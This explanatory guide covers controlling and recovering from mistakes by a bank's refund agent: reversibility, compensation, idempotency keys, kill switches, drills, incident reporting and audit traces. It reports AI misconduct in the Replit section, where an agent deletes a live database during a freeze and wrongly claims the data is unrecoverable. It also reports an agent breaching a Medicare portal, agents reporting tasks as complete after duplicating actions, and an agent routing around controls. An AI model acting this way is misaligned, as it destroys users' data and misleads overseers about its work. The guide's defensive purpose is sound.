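*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) sorts the effects of an agent's tool calls into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. An effect is reversible if the organisation can restore the earlier state, and compensatable if a new action can offset it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) uses slightly different classes, which are compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable. The partial class is useful because many remedies repair only some of the harm. The table gives invented examples.

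| Area | Reversible | Compensable, at least partly | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | A refund that the ledger has not posted | A posted refund, while the money is still in the account | A refund that the customer has spent and can't repay |
| Credit decisions | A refusal that the lender has not sent | A wrongful refusal, followed by a late offer | A house purchase that fell through because of the refusal |
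| Medical orders | A prescription that the pharmacy has not dispensed | A cancelled appointment that the hospital rebooks for a later date | A dose that the patient has taken |
| Messages | An email still in the outbox | A wrongly quoted fee, with a correction the next day | A diagnosis sent to the wrong person |

An action can become harder to reverse as time passes. A bank can cancel a refund before it posts, but a week later the money may be gone. The bank should therefore classify each action by how reversible it will probably be by the time staff notice a mistake.

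Compensation also doesn't erase what happened. Li counts a duplicate payment as a failure even if the agent later reverses it, since "a refunded double charge was still charged". The customer may have missed a bill before the refund arrived.

### Why the class should limit autonomy

Tallam argues that a policy which permits an action with outside effects should also specify how to compensate for it, and that actions without a remedy need explicit authorisation. A bank can try to recover wrong payments made by a refund agent, but a hospital can't restore patients' privacy after an agent sends their diagnoses to the wrong people. A person should therefore usually approve each diagnosis message before the agent sends it.

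Whether an action can be reversed is too crude a test to decide alone whether an agent needs approval. Nobody can unsend an email confirming that a claim has arrived, but the email is nearly harmless, so approving each one would waste staff time. A hospital can rebook a cancelled cancer appointment, but the delay may be serious. A sensible rule would let agents carry out reversible actions alone, cap compensable ones, and require approval for the rest, with exceptions based on how much harm a mistake could do. The organisation should have to justify exceptions for irreversible actions more carefully, because it can't repair the damage if it underestimates the harm.

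An organisation can also keep an action reversible for longer by delaying it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) describes a system that makes reversible changes in a shadow copy, holds outward-facing actions in an outbox and checks them before they take effect. If the refund bank held each payment for an hour, roughly half of the 100 wrong refunds would still be waiting at 11:00, and staff could cancel them without touching anyone's account. An hour's delay seems acceptable for a disputed fee but could be dangerous for an urgent prescription.

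### Taking back one wrong refund

The bank has to leave the wrong refunds in the ledger and offset each one with a new entry. Restoring the whole ledger to its 9:00 state would also erase every salary, card payment and transfer since then.

Tallam bases this kind of compensation on the saga pattern, an older database technique in which each step of a long task has a matching action that offsets it. If the task fails, the software runs the offsetting actions. Researchers have adapted the pattern for agents. *POLAR* (2026) summarises SagaLLM, which writes the offsetting actions while it plans a task and runs them in reverse order, and STRATUS, which keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate undo agent. The refund bank needs only one such action, so its staff can write and test it by hand:

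1. The software blocks further refunds of the disputed charge.
2. It finds the wrong refund in the ledger and saves an identifier for the reversal, such as "reverse-R1048", before it sends anything.
3. It checks that the recovery deadline hasn't passed and that the account still holds the £35. If either check fails, it passes the case to staff.
4. It asks the ledger to take back £35 and attaches the identifier.
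5. It reads the ledger to confirm the entry.
6. It tells the customer what happened and how to object.

The sequence may stop partway. If the software takes the money and then crashes, the customer sees an unexplained £35 debit. The software therefore has to record each completed step and, after a restart, continue from the first unfinished one.

Sah and colleagues interrupted four multi-step workflows partway through a change. Agents that only retried recovered in none of the runs, and attaching identifiers to individual calls didn't help. Software that checked the state of the system before retrying recovered in 26% of runs, all in one workflow, where it could detect what had already happened and had a permitted way to continue. In the other three workflows, it either couldn't detect the partial change or had no permitted way to repair it.

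The time limit for undoing an action also matters. Suppose the invented bank may take back a mistaken refund within 24 hours without the customer's agreement, but must ask her after that. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command-line tool built on a language model, proposes that each call return the time limit for undoing it, and that a chain of calls use the earliest limit. If each refund also triggered a £5 voucher that the supplier could cancel only within two hours, the bank would have two hours to undo the whole transaction.

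### When the ledger does not answer

Suppose the software sends the ledger a request to take back £35 and gets no reply. The ledger may never have received the request, or it may have posted the debit but failed to deliver the reply. If the software sends the request again, the customer could lose £70.

Checking the ledger before resending a request often prevents a duplicate, but not if the first request is still on its way. The software finds no debit and sends another request, and then both arrive. Li proves that no amount of checking can rule this out. Suppose the software always finishes the job within time *T* if its first request is lost, and the ledger takes time λ to show a new entry. If the first request is delayed by more than *T* + λ, the software can't tell it from a lost one until it has already sent the second. Waiting before resending prevents duplicates only if the bank knows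 the longest possible delay.

An identifier, which programmers call an idempotency key, makes it safe to retry a reversal without knowing whether the first attempt worked. The ledger carries out "reverse-R1048" once, and if it receives the same identifier again, it returns the original result without moving more money. This works only if the retry uses the same key, so the bank should derive the key from the mistaken refund's ledger number, not from the time of the request.

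Li measured how often agents duplicated actions in a sandbox of six simulated services, using nine recent models and 25,930 runs, most of them with a deliberate fault. Leading models told to act exactly once duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs when only the reply was lost, 56% when the request was still on its way, and 74% when the network delivered a request twice. Letting every action accept an idempotency key reduced duplicates across the experiment from 28% to 4%. These rates come from staged faults, so duplicates would be much rarer in a normal day's refunds.

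*UndoBench* reports worse results for lost replies. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of tasks when there was no fault. When the software around them automatically resent failed calls, they recovered from a lost reply in only 21% of the tasks they could otherwise complete. The resending probably explains much of the gap, since it happens before the model can check anything. Li also found that hidden retries reduced the share of tasks completed exactly once from 72% to 50%. When Sah and colleagues made every service honour keys, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. Their results come from just 12 workflows, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other tasks.

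The model shouldn't choose the key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models got all 40 right, but a bank can avoid this risk by having ordinary software attach the key.

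### Knight Capital's attempted fix

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a faulty update to ordinary trading software. One of its attempts to undo the update made the problem worse. The account below comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had written new code for the router that sent its customers' orders to the markets. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, so Power Peg was still active there. Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function. When flagged orders arrived, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth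 kept buying and selling without a limit. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working. But new orders still arrived with the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The old code had become dangerous because the orders had changed. Even a clean return to it would not have undone the trades Knight had already made. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold $3.15 billion short, so it owed shares it didn't own. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying most of the findings (SEC, 2013).

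A refund agent could go wrong in a similar way. If the payment tool used to accept pounds and now accepts pence, an earlier version of the agent would enter a £35 refund as 35, and the customer would get 35p. Restoring old rules can also widen the agent's permissions. If the bank added its hold on recently changed accounts last month, the rules from two months ago would not include it. The bank should test the old agent with the current tools and, if it also restores old rules, keep any newer restrictions.

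### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, his community for software companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent did this during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes. The freeze consisted of instructions to the model, and nothing outside the prompt enforced it.

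The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data. LatestLY reproduces his posts from 18 July. He first wrote that rollback was supposedly impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database, and then that "the rollback did work". The Stack noticed that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that included database changes.

SaaStr called the agent's claim a lie but also noted that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so a wrong guess is at least as likely. Either way, someone who believed the claim could have given up on data that was still there. SaaStr concluded that organisations need backup and recovery procedures that they have checked without relying on the AI.

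Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one and giving the agent access to the documentation. The current version of Replit's *Data recovery* warns that restoring a database doesn't restore the app's code, and that rolling back the app doesn't restore its database. It also says that users can restore a live database to a point up to 7 days back on one plan and 28 on others, so a user on the shorter plan who discovers damage after eight days can't restore the database to its state before the damage.

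### Finding and compensating customers

Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) summarises the OCC's framework for bank examiners. After an AI system makes a mistake that affects customers, the bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person, and independently verify that it has finished. A bank that has skipped one of these steps will struggle to show that it remedied the harm.

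Staff should recheck every case the faulty version handled, because complaints won't identify everyone affected. A customer who received an extra £35 has little reason to ring, and some of the 20 with refused claims will have accepted the answer. At the average pace, the faulty version would have handled about 400 cases in two hours, made up of about 340 requests of up to £100 and 60 larger ones that staff decided after seeing the agent's drafts. If staff search only for two monthly fees in one month, they'll miss any other fault in the new version.

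Some customers may have lost more than the refund they were owed. Most of the 20 refused customers probably need £35 and an apology, but without the money, one may have gone overdrawn and paid a charge, and another may have missed a bill. The ledger shows the charge but not the missed bill, so the bank has to ask customers. It also has to decide whether to reclaim the refunds it paid by mistake. Letting customers keep £35 may be kinder and cheaper than pursuing them for the bank's own error. If the bank does reclaim the money, it should exempt anyone the debit would leave overdrawn.

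Somebody outside the agent's team should then compare the list of affected customers with the ledger and confirm that each customer received the right amount and an explanation. The agent's own report isn't enough, because in Li's experiment agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. The checker should also follow up on returned letters, since a customer who has moved may not know that the bank owes her anything.

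### Testing recovery before widening

The bank can rehearse all this with test accounts and a copy of the ledger before it lets the agent pay anyone.

| Test | What the bank does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the earlier version under load | Sends 430 requests in an hour and switches versions halfway through | Minutes until the faulty version stops acting; requests lost or paid twice |
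| Reverse staged errors | Takes back 100 wrong refunds of £35, with ten replies from the ledger cut off and one restart partway through | Time taken, share of the money recovered, customers debited twice |
| Reconcile with the ledger | Compares every wrong refund with its reversal, account by account | Missing, repeated or unexplained entries |
| Find the affected customers | Gives a separate team only the version number and the times | Share of affected customers found |

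The load matters because requests keep arriving during the switch. At 430 an hour, a five-minute switch affects about 36 requests, each of which needs exactly one decision. The restart matters because the published evidence is limited. Sah and colleagues list faults during compensation as a distinct type but didn't test them.

Reconciling only the totals can hide errors. If the software misses one reversal and carries out another twice, it still takes back £3,500 for 100 wrong refunds of £35 each, but one customer has £35 too much and another has £35 too little.

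In the invented test, the reversals take three hours and recover £2,100 of the £3,500, or 60%. Of the other 40 accounts, 25 have spent the money, ten have moved it to another bank and five have closed. The testers chose what happened in each account, so the 60% is only as realistic as their assumptions about how quickly customers spend. The bank should base these assumptions on its own records of past mistaken payments, and repeat the test with a longer delay before anyone notices the fault.

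The result helps the bank decide whether its cap is low enough. If a fault used up the whole £7,500 cap in an hour and the bank recovered 60%, it would lose £3,000. If the bank is willing to lose only £2,000, it could cut the cap to £5,000, but refunds average £5,950 an hour, so staff would regularly have to handle some of them. It could instead keep the cap and raise the recovered share to about 73%. Holding payments in an outbox for an hour might achieve that, because the bank loses nothing on a refund it cancels before the ledger posts it.

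## Incident drills and stopping the agent

The cost of a faulty refund agent depends on how long it keeps issuing refunds and how much of the money the bank can recover. Before risking real money, the bank can run an incident drill to measure how long staff take to stop the agent.

### An agent that keeps running

A bank that rehearses only outages never learns whether anyone would notice its refund agent paying the wrong people. If the agent crashes, refunds stop, the queue grows and an alarm probably goes off within minutes. But the usual technical measures can all look normal while it pays the wrong people, because the agent still answers quickly, the ledger accepts its calls and the queue stays short.

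Staff who have practised restoring a service quickly after an outage may restart the agent, which then goes on paying wrong refunds. Knight Capital's staff increased the firm's losses by changing the software while it was still trading. In this kind of drill, the team should stop the payments before looking for the cause.

To notice the fault, the bank needs alarms on where the money goes. It could track refunds for each type of fee, the share of claims the agent grants, and the number of refunds held by the cumulative cap. The drill tests whether the alarms go off early enough and whether the person who sees one knows what to do.

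The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers IT risk at financial firms. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, it requires firms to test their continuity, response and recovery plans at least yearly and after substantive changes to systems that support critical or important functions. Firms must also test their crisis communication plans. A more detailed rule, given in Advisera's *Article 25*, requires the test scenarios to include severe but plausible disruptions.

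DORA doesn't apply to the invented British bank. For an EU bank, an agent paying wrong refunds all morning seems like a severe and plausible enough scenario to include in its tests. Letting an agent make payments also looks like a substantive change, but it requires an extra test only if the agent supports a critical or important function.

### Four ways to stop an agent

The Financial Stability Board counts "kill switch" mechanisms among six forms of human oversight, according to the law firm Freshfields. A bank can stop an agent in several ways, which affect work already under way differently.

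| Method | What stops | Queued work | Half-finished actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause new work | The agent accepts no new requests | Requests wait unchanged | The agent completes them, including the wrong ones |
| Block one action class | The policy layer refuses every refund call, but the agent can still read and draft | Refunds that the layer has already allowed may still go out | A refund that has reached the ledger posts |
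| Revoke credentials | The ledger and other systems refuse the agent's calls | Requests wait, though software may keep retrying them | The agent can't finish later steps or correct earlier ones |
| Disconnect the model's supplier | The model produces no more tool calls | Calls that the model has already produced may still go out | Each case stops at whatever step it had reached |

Pausing new work suits a planned update, where nothing is wrong with the cases in progress, but it is a poor response to wrong payments. If the bank holds refunds in an outbox for an hour before paying them, the outbox will contain about 170 refunds at the average pace, and a pause does not stop any of them from being paid. Whichever stopping method the bank uses, it needs a separate command to freeze the outbox.

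Blocking only one class of action lets the agent keep looking up accounts and preparing drafts for staff. A block on payments has to cover every tool that gives customers money. Otherwise, an agent that can't pay a refund may offer a goodwill credit instead. The policy layer should also send the model a notice that payments have stopped and that staff will decide the claim, so that the agent doesn't promise money it can't send.

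If the agent has found a route around the policy layer, the bank has to revoke its credentials. This may take longer to work than staff expect, because some systems accept a temporary credential until it expires, without checking whether it has been revoked. If the credential lasts 15 minutes, the agent could pay another 42 refunds after staff revoke it. Revoking credentials can also interrupt a case between the payment and the letter explaining it, so staff need a list of the cases that stopped partway.

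Disconnecting the supplier makes sense when the supplier is the problem, for example after a faulty model update. But it also stops every other service that uses the same model. If the bank's software automatically switches to a backup model, payments may resume under a model that nobody has tested on refunds.

Firms seem poorly prepared to go without a supplier for long. Lewis Silkin reports that respondents to the Bank of England and FCA survey classed many cloud suppliers as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA found one firm that had to redesign its product when the supplier retired the underlying model.

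If the agent issues wrong refunds, the bank should probably first block the refund class and freeze any outbox. If the ledger posts another refund after that, staff should revoke the agent's credentials at once. These controls have to work whatever the model outputs, because a message asking the agent to stop is only another prompt and may not stop it.

### One drill, minute by minute

In this invented drill, the bank uses a copy of the ledger and test accounts, and pays refunds without an outbox. A facilitator makes the fee system record each fee twice, once as pending and once as final, although the customer paid it only once. The agent mistakes the two records for a duplicate charge. The policy layer also finds two matching charges, so it allows the refund.

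The facilitator sends 214 claims an hour for £35 each, all about affected fees, which keeps the total just under the £7,500 cap. The analysts on duty know that the bank runs drills, but they don't know when one will happen or what the fault will be. An observer records the times.

| Time | What happens | Who acts | What the observer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The fault starts | Facilitator | Time of the first wrong refund |
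| 10:40 | An alarm shows that refunds for one fee have tripled | Analyst | Time to detect: 40 minutes |
| 10:41 | She compares three refunds with the customers' statements, which show one payment each | Analyst | Whether she identifies the fault |
| 10:43 | She rings the duty manager, who decides to block refunds | Duty manager | Who had to agree, and why |
| 10:45 | The policy layer blocks refunds, and the ledger posts no more | Engineer | Time to stop: 5 minutes; any later refunds |
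| 10:50 | Staff take over and check each claim against the statement | Refunds team | Claims decided and claims waiting |
| 11:15 | Waiting customers receive a message that gives a realistic date for a decision | Communications officer | Whether the message is correct |
| 11:30 | He decides whether the bank must report the incident and fills in the form | Compliance officer | Missing facts; time left before the deadline |
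| 14:00 | Refunds restart under a £1,000 cap for the first hour, after a repair and fresh tests | The executive who approved the agent's payments | Wrong refunds after the restart |

By 10:45 the agent has paid about 160 wrong refunds, worth £5,600. The fault is in the fee system, so restoring an earlier version of the agent would not have stopped them. A team that had only practised restoring earlier versions might have tried that first and lost another ten minutes.

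At the cap, the agent can make up to £125 in wrong payments each minute. A false alarm that stops it for half an hour delays about 85 refunds. That delay does less harm than a few minutes of hesitation in a real incident, so the analyst should be able to block refunds before she rings anyone. Restarting them should still need the executive's approval.

In the drill, an outbox that held refunds for an hour would have let staff cancel all 160 wrong ones, provided that the alarm counted refunds when the agent requested them rather than when the ledger paid them.

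### Keeping refunds moving

Before the bank lets the agent pay, staff check all 2,000 requests a day, so they can take over if the bank stops the agent. Afterwards, the bank will be tempted to move most of them to other work. If it keeps only the eight reviewers it needs for escalations and sampling, they can decide about 480 requests a day at six minutes per request. Stopping the agent for a whole day would then leave about 1,520 customers waiting.

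The bank could borrow trained staff from other teams, or deal first with customers who might become overdrawn without their refund. It could also let the agent prepare drafts, but only if the drafts are sound. In this drill, the drafts would contain the same mistake as the payments, and a tired reviewer might approve them.

As Mondaq reads the FCA's guidance, firms should have back-up options in case a key model fails. A phone line to a team of eight would count as a back-up, even if the team couldn't handle the demand. The bank should therefore run the fallback long enough to see the queue grow, because in a drill that ends ten minutes after the agent is stopped, the fallback will look adequate whatever its capacity.

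### What 45 minutes can cost

Let *C* be the hourly cap, *T* the time in hours from the first wrong refund until the agent stops, and *r* the share of the money that the bank recovers. If the agent spends the cap at a steady rate on wrong refunds, the bank loses

*L* = (1 − *r*) × *C* × *T*.

If the agent spends the whole cap in a burst, and *T* is less than an hour, the bank loses

*L* = (1 − *r*) × *C*.

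With 40 minutes to detect the fault and five to stop the agent, *T* is 0.75 hours. The earlier recovery test gave an *r* of 60%.

| | Burst | Steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | £7,500 | £5,625 |
| Money recovered | £4,500 | £3,375 |
| Loss | £3,000 | £2,250 |

The burst figure is an upper limit, which the agent can reach only if it has paid nothing in the previous hour, for instance when the service opens in the morning. In the middle of an average day, correct refunds use up part of the cap. When the agent stops 45 minutes after the fault begins, the last hour includes 15 minutes of correct refunds, worth about £1,490, which leaves room for about £6,010 of wrong ones.

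After an hour, the agent can spend the rolling cap again. If the drill had taken 75 minutes instead of 45, the agent could pay out £15,000 in two bursts, and the bank would lose £6,000. To keep the loss at £3,000, the bank would have to halve the cap to £3,750 an hour. But refunds average £5,950 an hour, so staff would have to handle more than a third of the money. The bank would do better to delay the change, improve its alarms and run the drill again.

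With only an hourly cap, stopping the agent sooner doesn't reduce the worst-case loss, because the agent could pay out the full £7,500 in the first few minutes. A second cap over a shorter period can help. In its busiest hour, the bank pays out about £1,880 every 15 minutes if requests arrive evenly, so it could set a limit of £2,000 for any 15 minutes. If staff then stopped the agent within ten minutes, it could pay out at most £2,000, of which the bank would lose £800. If they took 45 minutes, the agent could reach the shorter cap three times and pay out £6,000. The bank would then lose £2,400, compared with £3,000 under the hourly cap alone.

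The bank should base its cap on its slowest drill rather than on one good result. If three drills take 45, 50 and 70 minutes, it should use 70, since the response to a real fault may well be just as slow.

An hourly cap does not protect the bank from a slow fault. Twenty wrong refunds a day cost £700, which might not trigger any alarm, but after 30 days the total is £21,000. If staff recheck a random 50 of each day's 1,700 refunds, they have about a 45% chance each day of picking at least one of the 20 wrong ones. They would probably pick one within a few days, and a second drill could test whether they recognise it as wrong.

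### Deadlines to rehearse

A firm has to report an incident while its staff are still repairing the damage. The deadlines below come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), which supplements DORA, and from the FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026). The British column is for payment service providers, which would probably include the invented bank.

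| Report | EU: major IT incident | UK: reportable incident, from 18 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Within 4 hours of first detecting it |
| Update | Within 72 hours of the first report, even if nothing has changed, and again when normal activity resumes | As soon as practicable after each significant change |
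| Final | Within one month of the latest update | Within 30 working days of resolving it, or at most 60 in exceptional circumstances |

If an EU firm classifies the incident as major only after the first 24 hours, it has four hours from that decision. Firms can usually wait until noon on the next working day when a deadline falls at a weekend, but banks can't do so for the first report or the update. Suppose an EU bank notices a fault at 10:40 on a Friday and classifies it as major at 13:00. The first report is due by 17:00. If the bank sends it at 16:00, the update is due at 16:00 on Monday, so somebody has to work on it over the weekend. (Osborne Clarke's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2025) marks changes to DORA that the Commission proposed in November 2025, so a bank should check the current law before copying these deadlines into a plan.)

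The compliance officer in the drill would probably conclude that the incident isn't reportable in Britain. Under the new rules, a firm must report an incident that it reasonably believes risks intolerable harm to consumers, the soundness of the firm or other market participants, or the stability and integrity of markets. The FCA's examples for payment firms include failures that affect more than a quarter of normal transactions or more than £5 million of payments. The drill's £5,600 is far below the £5 million figure. For an EU bank, the answer depends on the separate criteria for a major incident.

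He should still write down his reasons, because the FCA treats linked events with a cumulative impact as a single incident, so a second fault with the same cause may change the answer. The bank also needs a larger version of the drill in which it clearly has to report, so he can practise filling in the form with what the team knows at the time. The EU's first report has to include when and how the firm discovered the incident, which criteria make it major, and whether the firm has activated its continuity plan. The final report covers root causes, costs and money recovered.

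AFME, which represents banks and other firms in Europe's wholesale markets, warned that the British regime could turn reporting into a continuous exercise and divert staff from managing incidents. The FCA acknowledges the difficulty and now asks for less information in the first report. It also suggests that firms phone or email their supervisor before submitting the report if an incident is urgent enough. A drill can show whether AFME's worry applies to a particular bank. If the engineer who should be blocking refunds spends 20 minutes answering the compliance officer's questions, the bank needs another person to relay the facts.

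### Whether near misses count

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose a model update makes the refund agent request hundreds of payments above £100 and the policy layer holds them all. Nobody loses money, but the bank has learned that it depends on a single control.

Under the FCA's March guidance, firms don't have to report near misses through the new process, but they should consider whether a general duty applies. Principle 11, for example, requires a firm to disclose anything the FCA would reasonably expect to be told. A firm would make that disclosure to its usual supervisor.

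In October the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, took a firmer position. Legal 500 reports that she confirmed the existing rules on major incidents "will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses" and called near-miss reporting for agents a regulatory priority. The Paypers (2026) presents the same message as a requirement for firms' reporting.

A speech can't change a rule, and "will extend" could mean either a new reading of the general duties or a future amendment. Until the FCA settles this, it is sensible to record near misses and discuss the serious ones with the supervisor.

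The bank also has to decide what counts as an incident or a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident by July 2025, and its own definition is so broad that every held refund could count as a near miss. The bank would do better to record cases where only the last remaining control prevented harm, or where an ordinary control stopped far more actions than usual. For example, one £140 refund held for staff review is routine, but 500 in a morning need an explanation.

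### The Medicare portal

A 2026 breach in Australia shows how long notification can take when nobody has prepared a way to report the breach. The agent belonged to OpenAI, so Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, could not have found the fault by testing an agent of its own. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI had given the agent an internal test task about public spending on medicine.

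Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

- On 19 June the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
- By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach after a retrospective review.
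- At 2:42 am on 10 September, 29 days after that, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for security tips from the public.
- At 2:12 pm on 11 September, the agency's security team found the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September the team confirmed the vulnerability.

The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records or personal information. According to ITPro, the company attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable.

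OpenAI had reason to check what had happened before alarming a government, but it could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. Reporting under DORA follows that order, with a brief first notice and the root cause only at the end. Services Australia also lost time, though far less. Its team took about a day and a half to see the email and four more days to confirm the weakness.

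The refund bank could have to receive an urgent warning or give one. In one drill, a supplier could email the bank's general security address at night to say that its model has been making wrong refund decisions since Tuesday. The observer would record how long the message took to reach someone who could stop the agent. In another drill, the bank would discover that its agent had tampered with another company's website, and staff would have to find a named person at that company and phone them the same day.

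### Around a table or on the live system

In a tabletop exercise, the team talks through an invented incident. This takes an afternoon and puts no customers at risk. It can reveal that nobody knows who may stop the agent, or that the only person with the password is on holiday. It can't test whether the team would detect the fault, because the facilitator announces it, and the team may assume the stop button works without testing it.

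A live exercise tests the real controls, but it can harm customers. If the bank staged its fee fault on the live ledger, customers would receive money that the bank might later take back. Customers with valid claims would wait while the agent was off, and a failed restart could turn the exercise into a real incident.

European regulators accept some of this risk. According to *DORA*, a page by Austria's financial supervisor, the FMA, significant firms must undergo threat-led penetration tests, including on live systems. Independent testers imitate real attackers, and the firm must fix the weaknesses they find. These tests look for weaknesses an attacker could use, so they don't establish whether staff would notice an agent making honest-looking mistakes.

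The refund bank can get most of the benefit without paying any customer wrongly. It can run the full drill on a copy of the ledger, then use the real stop button to halt the agent for ten minutes in a quiet period when it is working correctly. Even at the average refund rate, this would delay only about 28 small refunds. To check the live alarms, the bank could have the agent pay five staged refunds to accounts the bank owns. Senior managers should know about the exercise in advance, but the analysts shouldn't know when it will happen, since people find more mistakes when they expect them.

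Pressure for AI-specific exercises is growing. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended stress-testing firms' readiness for AI-driven market shocks, according to The Independent's *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’*.

A drill gives direct evidence about the controls it uses. If the stop button fails in a drill, the bank knows for certain that it can fail. It is harder to establish whether practice makes staff faster in a real incident, because real incidents are rare and no two are alike. The bank can get better evidence by changing the fault in each drill. If detection time falls from 40 minutes to 15 on a fault the analysts have never seen, they have probably improved. If it falls only when the bank repeats the double-fee fault, they may just have learned to recognise that fault.

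## Records that staff can follow

Weeks after a fault, a customer may ring the bank to ask why it paid her £35 and then took the money back. The person who answers probably never saw the case, and the version of the agent that handled it may be gone. The bank can explain what happened only if its records show it and its staff can understand them.

### What a trace must hold

A trace has to let someone who wasn't there reconstruct a single action.

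| Entry | What it records for a refund |
|---|---|
| Request | The customer's own words and when they arrived |
| Inputs and their versions | The fee records as they stood at that moment |
| Model, prompt and agent versions | Which versions produced the call |
| Tool calls | Each call with its exact details, and the reply |
| Rule applied | The version of the rules, the values checked and the outcome |
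| Approvals | Who approved the refund and what they saw, or why nobody had to |
| Result | The ledger's own entry number and amount |
| Later corrections | Any reversal, who ordered it and why |

Banks can easily neglect to record which version of each input the agent used. If the fee system corrects a date a week after the agent reads it, a trace that holds only a link to the fee record will show the corrected date instead of the one the agent read.

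The result has to come from the ledger, because an agent's log can be wrong about what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who used a web-browsing agent. In one session, the log listed three items as added to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

The invented trace below shows one of the wrong refunds, which the faulty version of the agent issued after mistaking two monthly fees for a duplicate charge.

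```
 1  10:12:04  REQUEST     Message: "You charged me twice in July"
 2  10:12:04  VERSIONS    Agent 4.2, model M-9, prompt 31
 3  10:12:06  CALL        List July fees on account 2204
 4  10:12:06  REPLY       £35.00 on 1 July; £35.00 on 31 July
                          (fee records, version 88)
 5  10:12:09  CALL        Refund £35.00 for the fee of 31 July
 6  10:12:09  RULES v17   Two equal fees: yes
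                          Ceiling: £35 of £100
                          Last hour: £5,445 of £7,500
                          Customer, 30 days: £35 of £100
                          Outcome: ALLOW
 7  10:12:09  APPROVAL    None needed; permission owner P. Nair
 8  10:12:10  LEDGER      Posted R1048, £35.00
 9  15:40:22  CORRECTION  T. Reid reversed R1048: fees for June
                          and July, both due
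10  15:41:03  LETTER      Explained the reversal and how to object
```

A complaints handler would see something like this:

> On 3 August the customer told us we had charged her twice in July. The agent found two £35 fees, dated 1 July and 31 July, and refunded the second (lines 1 to 8). Nobody approved this refund. The bank lets the agent pay up to £100 without approval, and Priya Nair, head of refunds, is responsible for that permission (lines 6 and 7). The refund was a mistake, because the fees were for June and July and the customer owed both. Tom Reid took back the £35 at 15:40, and we wrote to tell her how to object (lines 9 and 10).

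Ordinary software can produce most of this view by putting fields from the trace into fixed sentences. For longer cases, a model may need to write the account. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep such an account close to the record. Software first builds a structured report in which every positive finding must cite a trace entry, and a model then writes the account from that report. Human and model judges rated these accounts more faithful and more complete than those a model wrote directly from the trace.

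The method also labels whether each step depends on the agent's own statements or on replies from other systems. It treats a step supported only by the agent's own statements as consistent with the evidence. For payments, a bank should require support from another system.

### Why a complete log can be unusable

The ten lines above leave out most of what the bank would store, including the full prompt and every technical message. If the complete record of each refund ran to 3,000 words, the agent's 1,700 small cases a day would add up to about 5.1 million words.

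The agent's software may file the case under a conversation number, the policy layer under a call number and the ledger under R1048, which makes the entries hard to match. If the ledger uses British Summer Time and the agent's software uses Greenwich Mean Time, their entries for the same event will be an hour apart. Using one case number and one clock across all the systems solves both problems. Codes also need explaining in plain language. If line 6 contained only "R17.4 PASS", the complaints handler would have to find an engineer before she could answer the customer.

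Even a clear log may contain nothing that looks like an error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts traditional programs, which raise an error at the point of failure, with agents, which can fail silently and go on to produce a wrong result. Every step in the invented trace succeeded, and the only clue to the mistake is the two dates in line 4.

### The reconstruction test

The main test of the bank's records is whether staff can use them. The bank samples completed cases and gives each one to staff who did not handle it. They may use only the records they can open in their normal work, and have a set time, say 15 minutes, to answer three questions:

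- What happened?
- Why was it allowed?
- Who was responsible?

Somebody else then checks the answers against the ledger, the rules in force that day and the bank's list of who held which authority.

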